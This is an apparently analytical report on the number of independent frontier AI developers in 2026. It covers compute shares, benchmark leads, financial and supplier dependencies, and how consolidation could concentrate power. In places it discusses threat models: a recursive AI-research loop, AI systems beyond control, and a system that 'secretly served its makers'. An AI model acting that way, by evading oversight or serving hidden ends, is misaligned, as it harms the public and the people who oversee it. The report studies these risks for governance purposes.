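# The Number of Independent Frontier AI Projects and the Risk of Consolidation into One

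## What a frontier AI project is and why the number of them matters

A frontier AI project is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, from drafting a contract to writing software, whereas older AI systems typically did a single job. Most frontier projects today are private companies or divisions of them, usually called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A government could also run a frontier project, alone or with other governments.

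Only a handful of frontier developers exist, and there may soon be fewer. Their number matters because advanced AI could become a major source of economic, military and political power. If a small group directed the only project able to build the strongest systems, it is unclear who could stop them from misusing it. But competing developers may take risks that a single project with no close rival could avoid.

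### How a frontier model is made

An AI model of this kind is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's mistakes on its training data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Workers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from the internet. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on these examples, typically by having it predict the next piece of a text and correcting its weights after each error. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful.

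Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. The score may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right. Gains in capability had come mostly from larger models and more data, but through 2025 they came increasingly from post-training and from letting models work longer on each question.

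The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a chat interface and filters for harmful content, and deploys the result. A developer can deploy a model only to its own staff, in which case outsiders may know very little about it. Some developers instead publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model.

### Why so few organisations do it

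The main obstacle is cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing one leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Staying at the frontier costs far more, because a developer also needs computing power to run experiments, build the next model and serve customers. The research group Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly equally between research and serving users. By the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company's chips drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power about 1.5 million average American homes.

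Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Even very large sales do not reliably cover such costs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company took in $17 billion that quarter and still made an operating loss. A new company would need investors to fund spending on this scale long before it had comparable sales.

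Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably accounted for less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommendation systems and image and video generation.

Catching up is also cheaper than leading. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. However, distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself. This helps explain why many organisations have good models but few have the best. In cybersecurity, for example, the top open-weight model in October 2026 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's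 *Leading AI companies*.

### AGI, power concentration and consolidation

Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that would match or exceed skilled people at nearly all mental work. Today's models fall short of that. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong describes giving six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

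AGI could affect the number of developers because AI research is itself mental work. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours warns that a developer whose AI can do AI research could use it to build a better AI, which would do the research faster still. If the developer started this loop far enough ahead of its rivals, they might never catch up. The loop might also end quickly, in which case its rivals would close the gap, and nobody knows which is more likely.

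In this report, power concentration means that a small group gains control over others and can no longer be checked by courts, elections, rivals or the public. Wealth or size alone does not qualify. Large undertakings have so far needed the cooperation of many people. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Workers can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. A group with a big enough AI workforce could proceed without their consent.

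Consolidation is any fall in the number of independent frontier developers, such as from four to three, whether caused by a merger, a bankruptcy, a government order or something else. A developer is independent, roughly, if it can act, refuse or speak out without permission from another developer or from a shared owner, supplier or government. Centralisation is the extreme form of consolidation, in which only one project is allowed to train the most capable models, as would happen if a law reserved frontier training for a single body.

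### Number, lead and control

People often argue about the number of projects when their real concern is how far ahead the leading project is or who controls it.

How far ahead the leader is matters as well as the number of developers, and a lead is most naturally measured in time. If one of ten developers is three years ahead, the other nine may be unable to compete with it or even to understand what it has built. Two equally capable developers might restrain each other better than those ten would. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gap of seven points is about half a year of progress.

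By this measure, no recent lead has lasted long. Google took first place from OpenAI at the end of March 2025 and lost it 16 days later. Google led again in November 2025, OpenAI took the lead in December, and Anthropic took it in June 2026. Several of these margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so it would often have been fairer to call the developers level. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a developer using a much stronger model privately would not appear as the leader.

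The number of projects does not determine who controls them. A single project could answer to a company's chief executive, a defence ministry or a council of several states. In an invented story from 80,000 Hours, the US government merges all American AI development into one project under a nine-member council. The leading company, "Apex AI", gets only three seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Over several years, its executives and those of a second company come to steer every major decision, although there is still only one project.

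Even when there are several frontier projects, control over them can overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Anthropic's suppliers include two competing frontier developers, Google and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that five large technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Counting companies can therefore overstate how many are able to act independently.

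### The case for one project and the case for several

One argument for a single project is that it would have no domestic rivals to race. Racing means cutting safety work or caution to reach a capability before a rival does. A company that spends an extra three months testing a model may lose customers and investors to a competitor that does not, so every company may know that a slower pace would be safer and still not want to slow down first. A single project would also be easier to oversee, because inspectors would have only one organisation to understand and guards would have only one set of weights to protect from theft. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, is among those who have called for something close to this. In November 2024 it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

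One argument for having several projects is that they can check one another. A developer employs some of the few people who could recognise that a rival's system was unsafe or secretly served its makers, and it has a commercial reason to expose the problem. Customers and employees can also leave for a rival. Competition pushes developers to sell access to their best models when they might prefer to keep them to themselves. A single project could adopt rules requiring audits and shared access, but the people in charge could later drop them. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought tentatively favoured several projects, mainly because of the risk that a single project would concentrate power.

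Both cases have complications. Regulation might slow several developers down without merging them, and developers sometimes compete to look safer as well as to be faster. A single project might also race just as hard against a foreign one. Which case seems stronger also depends a good deal on which outcome someone fears most. People who think hasty work could produce AI systems beyond anyone's control have a strong reason to want less racing, while those who expect the systems to obey their owners will worry more about who the owners are.

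### One country or the whole world

Most of this debate is about the number of projects in one country or alliance, usually the United States and its partners. "One project" in that sense would still leave other projects in the world, above all in China. This distinction particularly affects the argument about racing, because merging every American developer would end the race between American companies but not the race with China. China might respond by merging its own developers.

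How much pressure the Chinese developers exert depends on whether one measures model capability or resources. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model in July 2026 that scored 157, a level OpenAI had passed about four months earlier, in March. The gap in resources is much wider. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI also found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

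Foreign projects are also an imperfect substitute for domestic rivals as a check on power. A Chinese developer might limit what a sole American project could do abroad, but it would be poorly placed to warn Congress about misconduct in that project, and the US government could ban its products. The number of projects worldwide could fall to one only if governments agreed to share a project or if one project pulled so far ahead that the rest no longer mattered.

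### The frontier in late 2026

In November 2026 the leading models were close enough that their order depended on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind them. Fable 5.2 also set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked Astra first on 206 professional tasks, though they judged it weak at software engineering. In October, Gemini 4 Argon had brought Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief*.

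The companies' finances were less even. Anthropic raised $107 billion through its stock market debut and a private placement, and Pejic (2026) argued in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that only Anthropic and Google could now count on enough capital to keep going. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter against Anthropic's $17 billion, and its operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable. Pejic's argument is a financial forecast, and OpenAI's position could still worsen or recover. Weeks before the article appeared, OpenAI's newest model was first or second in all three rankings.

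## How many frontier developers there are

The number of frontier developers depends on how close to the leader a developer must be to qualify. In late 2026, two or three companies shared the lead. About ten had been within a year of the lead that summer, and the lists of companies that have signed official AI safety agreements can be longer. The most useful count depends on its purpose. Someone who fears that one company will pull away from the rest needs to know who is only a few months behind. A regulator who wants outsiders to test every dangerous model needs a wider count, because a model can do damage without being the best.

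### Counting by capability

The most direct approach is to compare the models themselves. For its Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, or standard test, to show how well a model of any given capability should do. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks, and its score is the one that best explains all its results. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

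At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, 3.5 points are worth about three months. In Epoch AI's data up to mid-August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5. Taking the best model from each developer gives these counts:

| Furthest behind the leader | Lowest qualifying score | Developers | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 159.0 | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| 6 months | 155.5 | Those two, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, SpaceXAI | 6 |
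| 12 months | 148.5 | Those six, DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai, Thinking Machines | 10 |

Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and the other six are American.

Small changes in scores can alter the six-month count. DeepSeek and Meta missed the cutoff by only 0.3 points, and the uncertainty in a typical score is two or three points either way, so the count could easily have been eight. Scores also change as Epoch AI adds new test results. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave that OpenAI model a score of 166, but by late October Mantell and Stewart put it at 169. At 14 points a year, that revision equals about two and a half months of progress.

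By November the top score had reached 174. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI as tied at that score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 166, would be almost seven months behind, just outside a six-month count. But two weeks after Argon, Google released the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon, which was close behind the two leaders on Artificial Analysis' index in November. The number of companies at the front was therefore two or three, depending on the index.

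The number of frontier developers has both risen and fallen. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 on the index, and the best model from any other developer, Anthropic's Claude Instant, scored 121. The frontier was advancing by only about 6 points a year, so Anthropic was about ten months behind. OpenAI was the only developer within six months of the top. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months.

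### Turning points into months

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to convert a gap into time other than dividing it by 14. The first is to find when the frontier was last just below the lagging model's score, which overstates the delay. The second is to find when the frontier first rose above that score, which understates the delay. The third is to fit smooth trend lines and compare them.

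Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on its release in July 2026, narrowly beating an OpenAI model from 5 February and falling short of another from 5 March. It was therefore 5.3 or 4.4 months behind, depending on which model is used for comparison. Epoch AI's trend line passed 157.3 around 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they do not favour either side, but they hide sudden changes in pace.

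Such changes can be large. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The difference is probably because the frontier was moving unusually fast, with the top score rising by almost nine points between mid-November 2025 and late April 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored about six points above the trend for November, so a developer that had kept exactly to the trend would have been about five months behind.

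### Legal thresholds and official lists

Lawmakers need a definition that a company can apply to itself before anyone has tested its model. The EU AI Act uses the amount of computation in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess the risks. California's SB 53, a transparency law passed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

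The European threshold is now low by the standards of the leading companies. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Ten thousand of them running at a third of that speed would reach 10^25 operations in about two and a half weeks. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A company could therefore cross the threshold while well behind the frontier. The Californian revenue test has a different weakness, since Google and Meta pass it on their advertising income alone.

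Outsiders also struggle to tell exactly which developers have crossed either line. Epoch AI has little data on the training of closed frontier models since early 2025, so any count by training compute is partly guesswork.

Official agreements provide another list of frontier developers. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including IBM and Samsung but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Such lists, including the signatories of the White House's later accord with AI companies, depend as much on who was invited and willing to sign as on who builds the strongest models.

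### Allowing for size

A simple count gives a small developer the same weight as a large one. Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index instead, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each *s* is one firm's share, written as a fraction of the total. Dividing one by the HHI gives the effective number, which is how many equal-sized firms would produce the same HHI. Four firms with a quarter each have an HHI of 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 and an effective number of four. If one of them had 70% and the others 10% each, the HHI would be 0.52 and the effective number only 1.9.

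For example, Epoch AI estimated the computing power that the five largest developers used at the end of 2025, measured as the number of H100 chips that would provide it.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
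| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 0.222 |

One divided by 0.222 is 4.5, so these five developers were about as concentrated as four and a half equal ones.

The effective number is useful for comparing mergers. It would fall to 3.9 if Meta and SpaceXAI combined their computing power, and to 3.0 if OpenAI and Anthropic did. The simple count would drop from five to four in both cases.

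The figure of 4.5 is approximate. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind could have had as many as 2.5 million H100 equivalents, which would reduce the effective number to 4.1. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes the uncertainty to Google dividing its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products in proportions that outsiders cannot see exactly. The calculation also includes only five developers. Adding another the size of SpaceXAI would raise the effective number to 5.2. Nor does the formula account for links between the five, such as Anthropic renting computing power from Google.

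### Compute, revenue and users

The ranking of developers changes with the kind of share measured. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used nearly one and a half times as much computing power as Anthropic, but in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took 63% of the two companies' combined revenue. Some of the difference is due to the dates, because both companies were growing quickly. Even on the same date, however, shares of computing power and revenue would differ, because developers use much of their computing power for research, which brings in no money at the time. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

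Anthropic and OpenAI also account differently for sales through cloud providers, so two companies with identical sales to customers could report quite different revenue. Anthropic records the full amount customers pay in these sales as revenue and treats the cloud provider's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of such sales through Microsoft, and since April 2026 it has received no share at all.

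OpenAI has the most users, around a billion. Most people who use AI pay nothing for it, though, so a large audience can use a lot of computing power and bring in little revenue. Anthropic is stronger among businesses. Pejic puts its share of companies' spending on direct access to language models at 55%, nearly twice OpenAI's. Google is hard to rank on either measure because it sells much of its AI within its office software and cloud services, and shows AI answers to people who only meant to search the web.

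Computing power is probably the best of these measures for judging who could build the next leading model, since training requires it. Revenue is a better guide to who can afford to keep buying computing power, and the number of users is a better guide to a company's influence over the public.

### A two-firm frontier, but which two?

Commentators repeatedly described the frontier in 2026 as a contest between two firms, but they did not always name the same two. In July the Taiwanese news site 台灣產經新聞網 reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis saw a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, with Google in fifth place (*OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五*, 2026). Parekh named the same pair in late November, but a week later Pejic named Anthropic and Google.

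The three articles addressed different questions. SemiAnalysis pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding about the same amount of recurring revenue each month. It also thought Meta might overtake Google within six months and turn the duopoly into a three-way contest. Parekh compared the two companies' current models, sales, valuations and computing contracts. Pejic made a forecast about capital, so OpenAI could be level with Anthropic today, as Parekh said, and still drop out of the pair later.

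Google's position changed especially quickly. Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business* quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab" and had no chance of regaining the lead. Yet on 28 October, three months after the article that placed Google fifth, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's model at the top of its index. Anthropic and OpenAI overtook it within weeks. A count that dropped Google in July would have had to add it back by the autumn, which is a good reason to use a cut-off of six or twelve months rather than one based on who leads at the moment.

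### Chinese and open-weight developers

Judged by capability, the leading Chinese developers clearly belong in a worldwide count. In August, two of them were within six months of the top and four were within twelve. They can also beat the overall leader on particular kinds of work. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place overall, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of office-style knowledge work, as did models from Meta and SpaceXAI.

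Counts based on resources often omit these companies, sometimes only because the figures are missing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says that a developer with modest resources can be at the frontier if its models are competitive, as with the leading Chinese companies. But it began with American developers because its researchers know that industry better. The effective number of 4.5 therefore covers only American developers and does not measure worldwide concentration.

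Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. Publishing a model's weights lets many people use it, but few of them could train its successor, so it adds users much faster than it adds developers. The gap between open and closed models may also be wider than benchmark scores indicate, because there is some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily for benchmarks.

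Even so, a model some months behind can be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for Firefox to work out how to attack versions that lacked them. It broke into six recent versions for about $1,000 each. A count of all developers who can build a model with such abilities should include Z.ai, even though it was outside the six-month group in August.

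### Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral

Amazon and Microsoft have the money and data centres of frontier developers, but they rely heavily on other companies' models. Epoch AI's scores up to August 2026 include no model from either company later than December 2024. Epoch AI does not know how much computing power they devote to their own models, but thinks it could be a great deal. For now they are better described as companies that could join the frontier, for instance if a current leader failed.

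By contrast, the French company Mistral has long made developing its own models its main business, but the model it released in April 2026 scored 142.5, about 17 months behind the leader in August. All three companies signed the Seoul commitments, so a count of signatories includes them, but a twelve-month capability count does not.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Counts by capability also miss the stronger models that developers have not released. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a rare internal comparison using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Parekh reads OpenAI's chart as showing about 0.78 on its logarithmic scale for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. The drop from GPT-6.2 Astra to the unreleased model is larger than the drop between the two public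 models.

If only one developer had such a model, the true three-month count might be one. If Anthropic and OpenAI both did, the count at the front would stay at two, but other developers would be further behind than the public scores suggest. Perplexity results cannot be used to tell which is the case, because each developer measures perplexity on its own data and the results are not directly comparable across companies.

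## What makes one developer independent of another

Several developers can check one another only if each can act even when the others object. In 2026 many of the leading developers were also one another's investors, landlords or customers. In its share-sale documents, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Some of these ties would let one company stop another from training models, while others only give it a reason not to speak up about what the other is doing.

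### Shareholdings

A share usually gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote for the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Amazon and Google have large claims on Anthropic's profits but generally no votes. Just before its stock market debut in November 2026, Anthropic projected in a filing that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%. The debut went ahead and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so the final stakes are probably close to those figures. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), and Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of shares at the debut.

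A non-voting stake can still change its owner's incentives. Suppose Google learned that Anthropic was hiding a dangerous flaw, and that exposing it would cut Anthropic's value by $100 billion. Google would lose $13.7 billion on its Anthropic shares. It might gain more by winning Anthropic's customers, but a rival with no shares in Anthropic could expose the flaw without taking that loss.

Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held roughly 27% of OpenAI. It has also influenced OpenAI without having a vote. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

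### Rented data centres

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power, so their independence depends heavily on the terms of their contracts. A provider can raise the price, refuse to renew or, if the contract allows, cut off access.

Some cloud contracts mainly bind the customer. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay a minimum of about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves capacity idle. The Amazon commitment runs until April 2036. If Anthropic and Amazon fell out before then, Anthropic could train its models elsewhere but would still have to pay Amazon.

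A contract can also restrict the company that leases out the chips. According to 台灣產經新聞網, SemiAnalysis criticised Google for leasing Anthropic up to a million chips without keeping any right to take them back, and said this had left Google short of chips for its own models. Those terms protect Anthropic legally, but a supplier that controls the data centre could still break the contract and switch the chips off, and a court might take years to award damages.

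SpaceX's contracts are much looser. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, and rents computing power to two of xAI's competitors, Anthropic and Google. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told regulators. In June, the price of Anthropic's contract was $1.25 billion a month. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, and up to $120.5 billion in total. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027.

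At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX could therefore withdraw a large part of a competitor's computing power in about three months, and pre-training a single model can take that long.

Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power until June 2029, a total of about $30 billion (The Straits Times, *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google*, 2026). Google can end the deal on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, 2026). Google depends on SpaceX far less than Anthropic does, because it owns around a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

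Anthropic's main protection is that it rents computing power from many companies. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* thought this gave it more room for error than a smaller developer would have. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it also plans to set up its own data centres. But one supplier can still provide a large share of its computing power. By Epoch AI's estimate, a single Amazon campus in Indiana held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025, which was roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's total.

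The same cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models. Their online marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or nearly $15 billion. In a dispute, a cloud company could therefore hurt Anthropic's sales without disrupting the data centres Anthropic uses.

### Shared suppliers, customers and evaluators

The five best-resourced American developers run mostly on chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Nvidia can make a customer wait for the next generation of chips, but it cannot take back those it has sold. A delay would slow a developer down over a year or so, whereas the owner of a data center it rents could stop it much sooner. Anthropic uses all three companies' chips, which makes it less vulnerable to any one designer. But the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures all of them, so a war or an earthquake in Taiwan could cut off new chips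 to every American developer at once.

Governments have a different kind of power over developers. As a customer, a government can switch to another supplier and press its contractors to do the same. In 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. The episode is evidence that a developer can refuse an important customer, and Anthropic's valuation still rose to nearly $1 trillion that year. But every other developer could see that refusing had consequences, and one that relied more on government income might have given in.

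Evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour, can also be a shared weakness. If one evaluator tests every developer's models, a mistake in its methods could hide the same danger in all of them. Anyone able to pressure that evaluator could suppress several warnings at once. But an evaluator that works with several developers can compare them, and may be the first to notice that one has become careless. Two evaluators with different methods and different funders would keep most of that benefit with less risk.

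### Staff moves and copied models

Researchers often move between developers. In mid-2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design used in most language models, left Google for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, left Google for Anthropic.

Researchers who move between developers spread ideas, including mistaken ones, so developers may overlook the same problems. These moves could also discourage criticism, since people who hope to work for a rival have a reason not to criticize it. But the freedom to move is also a check on employers. A researcher who objects to a project can resign more easily if another developer is hiring, and will know to watch for similar problems there. If developers agreed not to hire one another's staff, they would look more independent, but their employees would have less power over them.

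Training on a rival's outputs, known as distillation, creates a dependence that is harder to see. A developer that relies on distillation needs continued access to a stronger model, and that model's owner can block its account. The student model may also copy the teacher's errors, and its developer is then less likely to recognise them as errors. Outsiders often cannot tell how much a developer has relied on distillation. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it competitive but thought it was too early to judge where its technology had come from.

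### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose someone is abusing a powerful AI system and *n* developers are in a position to notice. Each would expose the abuse with probability *p*. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one speaks out is:

P(exposure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.3, the chance is 30% for one developer and 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% for four.

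Now suppose all four depend on the same landlord or government, and there is a 50% chance that this dependence silences them all. The chance of exposure falls to half of 76%, or 38%, which is about what 1.3 fully independent developers would provide.

| Developers | Shared dependence | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 30% |
| 4 | None | 76% |
| 4 | 50% chance of silencing two of them | 63% |
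| 4 | 25% chance of silencing all | 57% |
| 4 | 50% chance of silencing all | 38% |
| 10 | 50% chance of silencing all | 49% |

Adding six more developers with the same dependence raises the chance from 38% to 49%, and adding more could never raise it above 50%. Halving the risk that the dependence silences every developer raises the chance from 38% to 57% with no new developers. Someone who wants more checks might therefore do better to help the existing developers find a second provider to rent from than to help found another developer that rents from the first.

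Nobody knows the real values, and *p* may change with the number of developers. Each of four developers might leave the unpleasant job of exposing the abuse to the other three. If that lowered *p* from 0.3 to 0.15, four developers with no shared dependence would have only a 48% chance of exposing it.

### Testing for independence

Since names and shareholdings reveal so little, it is more useful to ask what would happen in a dispute.

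**Can the developer keep training if a rival or a government objects?** The answer depends on how much computing power the objector could withdraw, how quickly, and how long the developer would need to replace it. Google is well protected against rivals because it owns so many chips. Anthropic is more exposed, particularly once SpaceX can give notice in 2027. OpenAI has reduced its reliance on Microsoft by also renting from Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google.

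No American developer would do well against a determined American government, which can pass laws and seek court orders as well as cancel contracts. Owning shares in the developers would give the government more power over them. Renting from many landlords would not protect a developer much if all the landlords had to obey the same order.

A developer's independence depends partly on who can remove its leaders. Google's parent company can replace the head of Google DeepMind, so DeepMind and the rest of Google count as one developer. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that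 the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Neither Amazon nor Google can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive by voting its shares. The arrangement that protects the founders from these rivals also makes it hard for ordinary shareholders to remove them. A developer can be highly independent and still abuse its power, so independence is valuable mainly when other developers have it too.

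**Who can read its models' weights?** Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and train it to ignore its safeguards. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft and Amazon offer OpenAI's models through their own cloud services, on computers that OpenAI does not operate. Encryption and access rules can make it difficult for a cloud company's staff to copy the weights, but outsiders need to know how well these protections work and who could override them. Access can also be useful, since a rival or regulator able to examine the weights might find a hidden flaw. The safest arrangement would probably let several outsiders inspect a model without letting them copy the weights.

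### When mutual dependence restrains both sides

One reply is that the dependence is mutual. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an estimate that OpenAI accounts for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. A supplier that earns so much from one customer will think carefully before cutting it off.

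This restraint works best when both sides would suffer about equally and equally soon. In June SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily rent Anthropic's capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. If so, SpaceX would lose little by evicting Anthropic, while Anthropic would have to look for a new data centre during a shortage.

In the third quarter a single customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX rented out the data centre after slow connections and mismatched chips made it hard to use for Grok. SpaceX would probably find another tenant while chips are scarce, but in a glut it might need Anthropic more than Anthropic needed it.

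Mutual dependence, even when well balanced, mainly protects the two companies from each other. If SpaceX discovered that Anthropic was misusing its models, or the reverse, the discoverer would risk billions of dollars by telling the public, which would discourage it from doing so. The dependence is most likely to help the public when the abuse would also harm the partner, for example if a developer tried to use its models to take over its landlord's systems. When both companies would profit from an abuse, outsiders need a third developer with no stake in either.

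## How fewer projects could concentrate power

If the United States and its allies merged all their frontier developers into one project, the people running it would have more computing power and talent than any one company had before, and fewer outsiders could restrain them. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought made this argument in December 2024 and updated it in March 2025.

### What a sole project would gain

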